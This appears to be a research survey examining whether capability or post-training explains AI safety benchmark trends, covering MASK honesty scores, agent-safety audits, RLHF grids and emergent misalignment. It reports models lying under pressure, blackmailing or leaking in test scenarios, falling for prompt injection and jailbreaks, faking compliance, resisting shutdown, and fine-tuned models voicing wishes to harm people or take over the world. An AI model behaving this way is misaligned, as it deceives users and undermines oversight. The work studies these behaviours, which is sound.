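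| Invented correlation of effort with capability | Invented correlation of effort with honesty | LiveBench correlation after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.47 |
| 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.87 |

The last row is a real possibility because preference training rewards answers that people like, and in many MASK scenarios the person giving the instructions wants the false statement. This training could make a model refuse to deceive or make it more willing to comply. If it made models lie more, the observed 0.47 would understate the link between capability and honesty.

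Changes unrelated to capability can move the score a lot. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) altered the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B as it generated text, and raised its MASK score from 53.6% to 81.2%. The unaltered score is close to this model's original "did not lie" result of 55.1%, so part of the gain could come from more evasive answers. Ren and colleagues raised the score of Llama 2 7B by 12.2 points by adding an instruction to be honest. Neither experiment varied RLHF, but both show that differences in disposition can be large enough to produce the leaderboard trend.

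The post's optimistic explanation is that alignment techniques work better on smarter models. To test this against the RLHF explanation, researchers would need models of several sizes from one family, each saved before and after the same preference training. If honesty rose by a similar amount at every size, the training would explain the improvement and capability would add little. A larger rise in the bigger models would support the optimistic explanation. Experiments that vary RLHF directly are a stronger test than adjusting leaderboard scores using guesses about RLHF effort.

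*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared versions of the Tülu and MiroThinker models after supervised fine-tuning with versions after direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training that needs no separate reward model. The versions with only supervised fine-tuning more often faked compliance with harmful requests, giving answers that looked harmful but were deliberately wrong, though the difference was not statistically significant. Faking compliance may also be a poor guide to lying on MASK. Across nine other models, the correlation between the two was −0.27, and with so few models only a correlation beyond about ±0.67 would have been significant.

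A new MASK study should report honest, lying and evasive answers separately. It could also analyse the scenarios that supply the facts in the prompt, which make up 274 of the 1,000 public examples. MASK assumes the model knows those facts, so unstable beliefs can't raise a small model's honesty score there.

### Results for newer models

The top scores on the MASK leaderboard now leave little room for improvement. Scale AI's *MASK* page listed a high of 96.13 in September 2025. An undated version of the page from Scale Labs lists 96.28, with four entries tied for first because their margins of error overlap. Scores reported outside the leaderboard still vary widely. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives about 45% for Code World Model, a programming model, and for most of the models compared with it, but 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It also reports a second honesty score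 that excludes cases without an identifiable belief, which addresses one of the objections to the leaderboard.

*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* repeats the original compute comparison with seven newer models. It is a preview by an independent researcher, who is holding back the models' names and scores for a later post. It reports that accuracy still rises with compute. Most of the seven also fit the old trend towards more lying, and several fall on or below its line. Two of the most accurate models are much more honest than the trend predicts. So more capable models don't necessarily lie more under pressure, but capability doesn't reliably prevent lying either. Differences in how developers train their models could explain the split, but the comparison can't confirm this because, as the researcher warns, estimated compute is confounded with post-training and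 the amount of reinforcement learning.

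## Comparing models from different developers: an audit of four agent-safety benchmarks

Leaderboards such as MASK's rank models from many developers together, so a correlation across those models mixes the effect of capability with every other difference between the developers. Wang and colleagues studied this problem in agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email. In a July 2026 audit, they reran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from nine developers, released in 2024 and 2025. They found no stable link between capability and safety. The direction of the correlation depended on the behaviour they measured, and its size changed when they added models.

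### What the model does in each test

- In R-Judge, the model reads 571 records of an agent's past actions and labels each one safe or unsafe.
- In InjecAgent, the model acts as an agent, and the content that a tool returns to it contains hidden malicious instructions. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *InjecAgent*, found that an agent built on GPT-4 fell for 24% of the attacks. The audit used 300 of their 1,054 cases.
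- In AgentHarm, the agent receives 44 harmful tasks, each with several steps.
- AgentDojo also tests resistance to prompt injection, but it checks what the agent actually did in a simulated workplace. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes 629 security cases, of which the audit used 100.

Only five models have AgentDojo results, too few for a ranking. Eighteen models completed the other three tests.

Wang and colleagues also measured capability themselves instead of relying on developers' published scores. They gave every model the same 500 MMLU questions and 198 GPQA questions under the same settings. When they split each of the three main safety tests into random halves, the two halves gave very similar results, so the tests had enough items to rank the models consistently. But they ran each model on each test only once, so they could not measure how much scores would change on a second run.

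### Three outcomes with different trends

The team also compared capability with three other outcomes. The first is task success, the share of 40 retail tasks that an agent completes in τ²-bench, which tests ordinary usefulness. The second is based on 100 decisions the model makes in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak information. The third is resistance to 50 harmful requests under three jailbreak templates. The team used three because half the models had perfect scores with only one.

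In July 2026 the team repeated the last two measurements on a larger set of models.

| Outcome | Correlation with capability, 2024–25 models | Correlation, expanded set | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | +0.60 (20 models) | not measured | |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) | +0.27 (−0.25 to +0.78) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) | +0.26 (−0.14 to +0.69) |

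In the original set, more capable models completed more tasks but also tended to blackmail or leak more often. The second trend is uncertain, since the correlation between capability and avoiding these harms was −0.44, with an interval from −0.85 to +0.09. The difference between the two trends is more certain. Among the 20 models with both results, the correlations differed by 1.00, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.48, and the difference held when any single developer was removed. So in this set, the ability that helped models finish tasks did not make them equally reliable at avoiding harm.

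The expanded set makes it harder to say whether capability is linked to blackmail. Among the 19 new models, the correlation was +0.07. The change in correlation doesn't seem to come from a different mix of developers, because subsets of the expanded set with the original mix had a median correlation of −0.17. The interval on the change includes zero, so the correlation may not have changed. If it did, better safety training in newer models could explain it.

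Wang and colleagues call all their analyses exploratory because they planned each stage after seeing the previous stage's results. Before collecting the last group of models, they predicted in writing that the blackmail correlation would fall between −0.20 and +0.25 and that its interval would exclude −0.44. The estimate was within the predicted range, but its interval, from −0.54 to +0.22, included −0.44.

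### A trade-off that disappeared

Early in the project, the team had only seven models with results on both R-Judge and AgentHarm. They scored R-Judge by specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly labels safe. Specificity and AgentHarm safety had a correlation of −0.64, so the models that raised fewer false alarms seemed to carry out more of the harmful tasks. One possible explanation is that some models are more cautious in general, which makes them refuse more harmful tasks but also label more safe records unsafe.

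With 18 models the correlation was +0.02. Wang and colleagues then drew random groups of seven from the 18, and a quarter of the groups had a correlation of ±0.5 or stronger. Chance alone would give almost the same result, since the correlation between two unrelated rankings of seven models reaches ±0.5 about 27% of the time and ±0.64 about one time in seven.

Even the figure for 18 models is unstable, ranging from −0.22 to +0.39 when one developer at a time is left out. A significance test would not have ruled out every misleading result either. The correlation between MMLU and R-Judge specificity was 0.85 among the first nine models, which would easily pass such a test. It was 0.16 among 20 models, which suggests that the first nine were unrepresentative of the rest.

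### Differences between developers

The expanded set includes models from 12 developers. Six of them have at least four models each, so the team could calculate the correlation between capability and safety separately for each of those six.

| Developer | Models | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
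| Qwen (Alibaba) | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Average, weighted by number of models | | −0.14 | +0.26 |

None of these twelve correlations is convincing on its own. Even if capability and safety scores were unrelated, they would rank four models in the same or exactly opposite order one time in twelve. The averages are also imprecise, because chance could produce an average between about −0.4 and +0.4 even if capability and safety were unrelated within every developer. The table therefore gives no evidence of a common trend within developers, but it can't exclude a modest one.

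The differences between developers are clearer. Wang and colleagues adjusted each model's safety rank for its capability and measured how much of the remaining variation lay between developers. The effect size, which runs from 0 if developers don't differ to 1 if the developer accounts for all of that variation, was 0.34 for blackmail and leaks and 0.57 for jailbreaks. Removing any one developer left the first figure between 0.27 and 0.39 and the second between 0.41 and 0.69. Among three models with similar capability scores, for example, OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks 99% of the time, xAI's Grok 4.3 70% and DeepSeek-V3 19%.

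Differences in safety training are an obvious explanation, but the audit does not measure training. Models with equal scores on MMLU and GPQA may also differ in their skill as agents. Whatever the cause, differences of this size between developers can distort a correlation across all models, as in the invented example of developers A and B.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) contains a similar result for languages. Across 100 combinations of ten models and ten languages, higher MMLU accuracy went with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.47). After the researchers removed each model's and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03, so a model was hardly any safer in the languages where it did unusually well on MMLU. This adjustment also removes any real effect of differences in overall capability between models, so it doesn't rule out such an effect.

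### Scoring rules can create or hide a link

R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines precision, the share of the model's "unsafe" labels that are correct, and recall, the share of unsafe records that the model labels "unsafe". F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A program that labels every record unsafe catches all the unsafe ones, so its recall is 1. Its precision is the share of records that really are unsafe, 52.7%. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.690, although it cannot tell a safe record from an unsafe one. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than this, between 0.30 and 0.57. *R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with random guessing, which scores about 0.51. Of those, only GPT-4o, at 0.74, would have beaten the program that labels everything unsafe.

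Very different models can also get similar F1 scores. Llama 3.1 8B correctly labelled only 4% of the safe records because it labelled almost every record "unsafe". Its results imply an F1 of about 0.70. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly labelled 97% of the safe records but missed many unsafe ones, and it also scored 0.70.

The correlation with capability also depends on which score is used. The correlation with MMLU was +0.76 for F1 but only +0.16 for specificity. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct labels on safe records and on unsafe ones, so a model that gives every record the same label scores only 0.5. Balanced accuracy had a correlation of +0.71 with MMLU, so more capable models do seem to be better at telling safe records from unsafe ones, which specificity alone would not show.

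In InjecAgent, models sometimes produce output that the scoring program can't use. The main score excludes these cases, which are more common among weaker models. Llama 3.1 8B gave usable output in only 116 of 300 cases and resisted the attack in 31.9% of those. Counting every unusable output as a successful attack would lower its score to 12.3%, while counting them all as safe would raise it to 73.7%. A weak model can therefore look very vulnerable or fairly safe, depending on how researchers count its unusable output.

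*AgentHarm* (2024) deliberately includes capability in its harm score, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe in the audit. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models, at 0.89, and the second-lowest GPQA score. It may have refused the tasks or been unable to finish them. Across 19 models, the safety score correlated at 0.69 with a separate measure of how often models refused, so refusals probably explain much of the score but not all of it.

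### Is there a general alignment factor?

The audit found little evidence that safety is a single trait. If it were, models that did well on one of these tests would usually do well on the others, but the correlation was +0.30 between R-Judge specificity and InjecAgent, +0.02 between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. Wang and colleagues also looked for a common factor in these scores and the two capability measures. When they used the models' ranks, no factor was stronger than random data could produce, though with 18 models they could have missed a moderate one. The strongest correlation was between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks, at +0.72 after adjustment for capability. Both measure compliance with harmful requests, so their correlation is little evidence about other kinds of safety.

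Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, compared 12 models on four benchmarks and found little agreement between the rankings, scoring 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). But two of the benchmarks were poorly suited to ranking these models. On InjecAgent, ten of the models resisted every attack. On AgentDojo, three of the strongest models fell for every attack, which Li and colleagues attribute to capable models following all instructions, including injected ones. Since the same three models resisted every attack on InjecAgent, a fault in the test setup seems at least as likely.

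In *Pressure Reveals Character*, by contrast, Petrova and Burden (2026) did find a common factor. They tested 24 models from nine developers in 904 scenarios that put the model under pressure, often over several turns of conversation. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the responses from 1 to 5, and the researchers grouped the results into 37 behaviours, such as sycophancy and power-seeking. A single factor accounted for 60.2% of the variation between models, compared with 7.8% for the next. Petrova and Burden call it a general alignment factor, by analogy with the general factor in human intelligence tests.

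The testing method may explain part of the disagreement. All 37 scores come from one set of scenarios and one judge, and some of the behaviours, such as deception, strategic deception and deception resistance, overlap heavily. A narrow test is more likely to produce a single factor. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found one dimension behind refusals of many kinds of harmful request within a single benchmark, MultiJail. The benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' audit use different tasks and scoring methods, so a common factor would have to appear despite those differences.

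Differences between developers could also produce the factor. The five highest-scoring models in Petrova and Burden's study came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the three lowest came from Mistral. A developer that trains its models carefully to be honest probably also trains them carefully not to manipulate people. Scores for the two behaviours would then correlate across developers, even if training one had no effect on the other. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that similar training across behaviours could explain their result.

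They also checked whether the factor simply measured capability. Among 19 models, it had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The factor and the index therefore share about 52% of their variance (0.72 squared), but differences between developers could explain some of this overlap.

The trend within each developer's models also depends on the test. In Petrova and Burden's results, scores rose with size among Alibaba's four Qwen3 models, and Google's newer models beat its older ones. In Wang and colleagues' audit, more capable models from both developers tended to do worse on blackmail and leaks. The two studies tested different models, so the contrast is only suggestive.

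Of the 37 behaviours, only self-preservation didn't follow the general factor. Its loading, or correlation with the factor, was −0.113. Petrova and Burden interpret this to mean that better-aligned models are less inclined to preserve themselves. But their scoring guide gives the top mark to a model that supports keeping its own off switch, so a high score means less self-preservation. The negative loading would therefore mean that better-aligned models were slightly less willing to accept shutdown. With only 24 models, chance could easily produce a correlation this small, so the data don't support either interpretation.

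## Varying model size and the amount of RLHF separately

Unlike outsiders who compare finished models, a developer can control how much safety training each one gets. In a grid experiment, the developer trains models of several sizes by the same recipe, saves each one after several amounts of RLHF, and runs the same safety test on every saved version. Because every size appears with every amount of RLHF, the two factors no longer rise together. Researchers at Anthropic ran early experiments along these lines in 2022 and 2023, and found that the effect of size on safety often depended on how the models were trained.

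### How to read a grid

The safety scores in this grid are invented and run from 0 to 100.

| Invented model | 50 RLHF steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | Gain from RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 | 54 | 58 | 8 |
| Medium | 48 | 58 | 68 | 20 |
| Large | 46 | 62 | 78 | 32 |

Each column shows the effect of model size at a fixed number of RLHF steps. After 50 steps, the large model scores 4 points lower than the small one, but after 1,000 steps it scores 20 points higher. Each row shows the effect of RLHF at one size. The large model gains 32 points and the small one gains 8. The effect of RLHF therefore depends on model size, and this interaction is the 24-point difference between the two gains.

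For the four corners of the grid, the score equals 50 − 4L + 8R + 24LR, where L is 1 for the large model and 0 for the small one, and R is 1 after 1,000 steps and 0 after 50.

A leaderboard usually shows only part of such a grid. Suppose it lists the small model with 50 steps of RLHF and the large model with 1,000, because the developer who could afford the large model also paid for more RLHF. The large model leads by 28 points. Increasing size alone changes the score by −4 points and increasing RLHF alone changes it by 8, while the remaining 24 points appear only when both increase. No calculation can divide those 24 points between size and training. The partial correlation applied earlier to the MASK leaderboard has no term for them, because it assumes that extra training effort adds the same amount of honesty at every level of capability.

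If larger models gain more from the same RLHF, capability affects safety by making training more effective. In the invented grid, scaling up from the small model to the large one gains 20 points with 1,000 steps of RLHF but loses 4 points with only 50 steps. This would not mean that stronger models need less safety training.

The size of the interaction between model size and RLHF also depends on whether a study measures changes in percentage points or as proportions. If RLHF cuts a small model's unsafe rate from 40% to 20% and a large model's from 10% to 5%, the small model improves by more percentage points, but both rates halve. A model that already scores near a benchmark's limit also can't improve much on it. A study should therefore publish the score for every combination of model size and RLHF amount, so that readers can check whether this limit explains an interaction.

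### Red teaming at three sizes

The earliest of the Anthropic studies varied the kind of training, not the number of RLHF steps. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, tested models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. They made four versions of each size:

- a plain language model with one example conversation in its prompt
- a prompted model that had seen 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation
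- a rejection-sampling model, which wrote 16 answers and kept the ones that a preference model rated least harmful
- an RLHF model, which the team trained to get high ratings from the same preference model.

The team recruited 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to red team the models, or get them to produce harmful output. For each conversation, the team used the preference model's rating of the worst answer as a harmlessness score.

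By this score, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three versions showed no trend with size. The rejection-sampling models were the hardest to attack overall, though the RLHF model was equally hard to attack at 52 billion parameters. A researcher who tested only one version would have seen a trend with size only if that version was RLHF.

The score favours the RLHF models, however, because they were trained to raise it, and Ganguli and colleagues note that they expected these models to do well on it by design. A larger model may simply be better at producing what the preference model rewards. The crowdworkers also rated how successful their attacks were, and those ratings showed no clear trend with size for any version. But the ratings were noisy. When reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, agreement was only 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect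 agreement. The ratings could therefore have missed a real trend, but they give no independent support for one.

The team also paired each model with a preference model of the same size, so the 52-billion-parameter model was trained with a 52-billion-parameter preference model. If larger preference models give better feedback, they account for part of the apparent effect of model size. The team calls the pairing arbitrary and notes that a small model could be trained with a large preference model. Testing every combination of the two sizes would separate their effects.

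Differences between the attackers are a less likely explanation. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attempts, and some were much better than others. But the main results held in a statistical model that controlled for each worker's skill, the harmfulness of the planned attack and the recruitment platform. The model also included interaction terms for size and version.

### Eight sizes and eleven amounts of RLHF

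Perez, Ringer and colleagues (*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, 2022) studied behaviours such as sycophancy and stated wishes to avoid shutdown. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, 2023) cite that work as evidence that the amount of RLHF can significantly change a model's results on tests of personality, political preference and harm, even when model size stays the same. They conclude that their own study had to control for the amount of RLHF.

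They therefore built a full grid of eight model sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, and eleven amounts of RLHF, from 50 to 1,000 steps. All the models learned from the same human feedback data. The RLHF was meant to produce helpful assistants, so more steps here don't simply mean more safety training.

The team used three tests of bias:

- BBQ's ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that the passage doesn't say. The bias score is 0 if wrong answers favour no side and 1 if every answer follows a negative stereotype.
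- Winogender, where the model fills in a pronoun for a worker such as a nurse. The score is the correlation between the model's use of female pronouns and the real share of women in each occupation.
- A new admissions test, where a law professor asks whether to admit a student to a class. The score is the difference in the probability of a yes between Black and white students who are otherwise identical.

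"The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models" poses each question in three ways: alone, with a request to avoid bias, and with that request plus a prompt to reason about how to avoid bias. It calls a model's ability to reduce its bias on request "moral self-correction".

| Test | Effect of size, question alone | Effect of more RLHF on the largest model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
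| BBQ | bias near 0 in smaller models, rising to about 0.20 above 22 billion parameters | less bias with all three prompts | RLHF reduces bias most in the largest model |
| Winogender | no clear trend, correlation about 0.6 | no clear effect | none visible |
| Admissions | near 0 below 52 billion parameters, then against Black students | shifts towards admitting Black students | RLHF has most effect above 22 billion parameters |

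The BBQ results resemble the invented grid. When given only the question, larger models were more biased. After 800 steps of RLHF, asking the largest model to avoid bias cut its bias score by about 43%, and adding the reasoning prompt brought the reduction to about 84%. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at following instructions and at learning what people mean by bias. On this account, larger models are more prone to the harmful behaviour but also easier to correct.

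But part of the interaction may arise because the smaller models had bias scores near zero with the question alone, which left RLHF almost no room to reduce them. A model that guesses at random also scores near zero, because it goes with and against stereotypes about equally often, so a score near zero doesn't mean that a model handles the questions well. Accuracy on the ambiguous questions, measured from the same answers, rose with size for all three prompts, even where the bias score got worse.

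In the admissions test, the largest model, given the request but no reasoning prompt, was 15 percentage points less likely to admit Black students after 50 steps of RLHF. It treated the two groups equally at around 600 steps, and by 1,000 it was 10 points more likely to admit Black students. With the reasoning prompt, it reached equality at about 200 steps. The team takes no position on whether favouring Black students is wrong, since it may be a justified correction in some settings. If the goal is equal treatment, RLHF helped up to about 600 steps and then made the results worse. Testing only at 50 and 1,000 steps would have shown the gap shrinking from 15 points to 10, but not that it had disappeared in between.

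After 50 steps of RLHF, asking models to avoid bias lowered the correlation on Winogender only in those with at least 22 billion parameters. The team suspects that RLHF made no difference because the task was too easy to leave room for improvement, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the smaller models still had plenty of room to respond. Longer RLHF also made the scores less reliable, because models tended to put all their probability on the pronouns of one gender.

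Ganguli and colleagues concluded that moral self-correction emerges at 22 billion parameters, but later work has challenged this. The title of *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) contradicts the threshold, and *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) argues that models don't use outside feedback effectively when self-correcting. Ganguli's 2023 grid had one training run per size, so we can't tell from it how much the threshold would shift with a second run or different training data.

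### Why equal steps can mean unequal training

One RLHF step is one update of the model's parameters after it has produced a batch of answers and received rewards for them. Giving every model 1,000 steps equalises the number of updates, but the updates may change some models more than others. Developers may use larger updates for some sizes, and larger models may be trained with better preference models, as they probably were in the red-teaming study. The feedback may also suit some sizes better than others. In that study, the harmlessness comparisons used to train the preference models came from attacks on the 52-billion-parameter prompted model, whose answers may have differed from those of a much smaller model.

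Another way to measure RLHF intensity is the distance between the trained model and its starting point, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single prompt it is:

KL = sum over possible answers of p_new × ln(p_new / p_old)

Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities of an answer before and after training. Researchers average the result over many prompts. Many RLHF recipes subtract a multiple of this distance from the reward, which penalizes large changes from the original model.

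Suppose model A refuses a harmful request 20% of the time before RLHF and model B refuses it 60% of the time. After the same number of RLHF steps, both refuse it 80% of the time. If refusing and complying are the only possible answers, the KL divergence of the trained model from the original is 0.83 nats for A and 0.09 nats for B. By this measure, RLHF changed A about nine times as much as B in the same number of steps.

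Whether to compare models at equal steps or at equal distance depends on why the distances differ. If larger models move further because they learn more from each step, distance is a mediator, and comparing at equal distance would remove part of the real effect of size. If they move further because the developer chose larger updates or a better preference model for them, comparing at equal steps would attribute the effect of those choices to size. If a study reports both measures, readers can check how much the choice between them matters. Neither measure shows which behaviour was rewarded, and 1,000 steps towards helpfulness may have the opposite effect on refusals from 1,000 steps towards caution.

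### Why size is not the same as capability

The columns of these grids compare models by size, which is an imperfect proxy for capability. Size and capability should rise together within a family whose models share the same data and recipe, but they often don't across families, because capability also depends on the amount and quality of the training data. By the formula Ren and colleagues used to estimate compute, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²³ operations. Training one with 70 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes only 4.2 × 10²³, so the smaller model could easily be the more capable one.

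Even the parameter count is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B has 80 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token, so it could count as one of the larger open models or one of the smaller ones.

RLHF can also change capability, so a model may become more capable along a row of the grid while its size stays the same. Researchers can account for this by testing both capability and safety on every saved version.

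### The same question across finished models

Newer evidence on size comes mostly from finished models. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models from 13 families, ranging from 3 billion to 235 billion parameters. They did not train any of the models themselves. They measured how often attacks, including 56 jailbreak techniques, produced unsafe responses on five sets of harmful requests.

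Attack success showed no consistent relationship with model size. It fell with size in Google's Gemma family and rose in the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek-R1-distilled families. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to be more vulnerable in most open families. Some of these trends rest on very little data, since the comparison includes only two Gemma models and two GPT-OSS models.

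The scoring may also distort the ranking. For each set of requests, a model's overall score uses the attack setting that worked best against it. Models that can switch extended reasoning on and off faced these attacks in both modes, so they had twice as many chances to get a bad result. The team acknowledges that safety data, methods and effort are not comparable across developers. It gives this as a reason not to draw conclusions about model architecture, but the same reason applies equally to conclusions about size.

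Comparing models built from the same starting model gives better evidence about the effects of training. DeepSeek made one of its models by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model from Meta on examples of reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 model. One type of attack adds text to the end of a harmful request that imitates the start of a cooperative chain of reasoning. On AdvBench, one of the five sets, these attacks succeeded 7.9% of the time against Meta's model and 58.6% against DeepSeek's version. The two models have the same number of parameters, so size can't explain the difference. But the same kind of training gave Qwen3-8B some protection against these attacks, which fits poorly with the team's conclusion that such training systematically weakens safety.

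The team also compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models made from the same base. The reasoning models were generally more vulnerable to jailbreaks, but reasoning helped when the attacker wrote the opening words of the model's response. Both models in each pair have the same size and pre-training, so the comparison shows that post-training matters. However, a developer who makes two products from one base may change the data, the rewards and the length of training all at once, so the comparison doesn't show which part of post-training matters.

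Results can differ even when size and training are identical. On SORRY-Bench, with no added reasoning text, Qwen3-32B gave unsafe responses 7.0% of the time with extended reasoning off and 21.9% with it on. The second figure includes cases where the visible reasoning was harmful but the final answer wasn't. Counting only final answers gives 13.3%, still nearly double the rate with extended reasoning off.

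### Changing the training and keeping the model fixed

In 2026, OpenAI published *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, in which Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point with the same computing power. One received OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning. For the other, the team replaced 5% of the training data with realistic conversations and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction.

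The second model did better on 44 of 53 tests of safety and benefit to users, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant. When the team used only health conversations for the 5%, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health.

As a further control, the team trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the chosen traits. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven. This suggests that what the training rewards matters more than the number of steps or examples. A measure of RLHF intensity that counts only steps would be the same for both models.

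The same change in training also raised capability scores.

| Capability test | Standard training | With 5% trait training | Gain in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 71.5% | 76.2% | 4.7 (2.2 to 7.1) |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2% | 71.0% | 4.8 (−1.1 to 10.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4% | 30.5% | 7.1 (4.8 to 9.4) |

If these two models appeared on a leaderboard, the more capable one would also look safer, although a difference in training caused both gains. This is direct evidence that post-training can link capability and safety in a way that makes comparisons between developers hard to interpret. The gain in capability may still have contributed to some of the safety gains, since the experiment did not vary capability separately.

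Some of the improvement came with more refusals. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the safety tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the team compared only cases where neither model refused, so greater caution doesn't explain all of the improvement. On 16 tests that used data from real use of OpenAI's products, the average gain was 3.6 points, so the 9.1-point average may overstate how much improvement users would notice.

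These experiments vary the training but not the model size, so they can't show whether a larger model would gain more from the same 5%. Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared 13 finished OpenAI models on 33 safety tests. The average correlation between the tests was 0.107, and it fell to 0.063 after the team removed the part of each score that a capability measure could predict. The drop doesn't show that capability itself produced part of the agreement between tests, because if OpenAI's more capable models also had better safety training, the adjustment removed some of that training's effect too.

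## Model size and length of fine-tuning in emergent misalignment

Further training can also undo a finished model's safety by accident. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code and found that, on questions unrelated to programming, it expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world. They used the term emergent misalignment for cases where fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated settings. Some later studies suggest that larger models are more prone to it, which would make capability a risk in itself. But the result depends on how much training each model received, as it does in the grids of model size and RLHF.

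### Thirteen models and their controls

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the GPT-4o experiment and extended it to 12 open models from four families, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code for 43 steps, and a second copy the same way on secure code. They ran each training with two random seeds and saved the models every five steps.

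Each finished model then completed 240 sentences three times each. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code completed it by ending the friendship, and the copy trained on insecure code by threatening the person with a gun. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored every completion from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. Severity is the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's.

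The secure copy is a matched fine-tuning control. Almost any fine-tuning can change a model's safety, and subtracting the control's score removes the part of the change that both copies share. The choice of baseline can matter a lot. GPT-4o scored 75.5% on TruthfulQA before fine-tuning, 83.0% after training on secure code and 63.5% after training on insecure code. The insecure version therefore scored 12 percentage points below the original model and 19.5 below the control.

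| Model | Parameters (billions) | Severity, seed 1 | Severity, seed 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 | 3.74 |
| GPT-4o | 200 (estimate) | | | 2.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 | 1.82 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 | 1.53 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 | 0.67 |
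| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.35 (not significant) | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 70 | 0.33 (not significant) | −0.37 | −0.02 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | −1.46 (not significant) | −0.48 (not significant) | −0.97 |
| Four other models | 4 to 30 | | | 0.00 to 0.27 |

Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed significant misalignment with both seeds. Across all 13 models, size and severity of misalignment had a correlation of 0.67, which would rarely arise by chance.

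### How much of the link is due to size?

The correlation depends on the models with about 200 billion parameters or more. Among the nine smaller models, the averages in the table give a correlation with log size of only about 0.3, and the threshold for significance with nine models is 0.67. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o alone could produce the overall correlation, or that it could reflect differences between model families. Two of the four largest models are versions of the same DeepSeek model, and the size of GPT-4o is an outside estimate.

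The evidence for a threshold at 200 billion parameters is also weak. Llama 3.1 70B was more severely misaligned on average than Qwen3-235B, but it doesn't count as consistently affected because its first run narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). That run's severity was 0.99, compared with 1.02 for Qwen3-235B.

Models of the same size can differ in emergent misalignment as much as models of very different sizes. DeepSeek-V3.1 was twice as severely affected as its base model. Of the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, only the one without instruction tuning was affected. Post-training before the experiment may therefore matter as much as size, and it may increase the effect in some models and reduce it in others.

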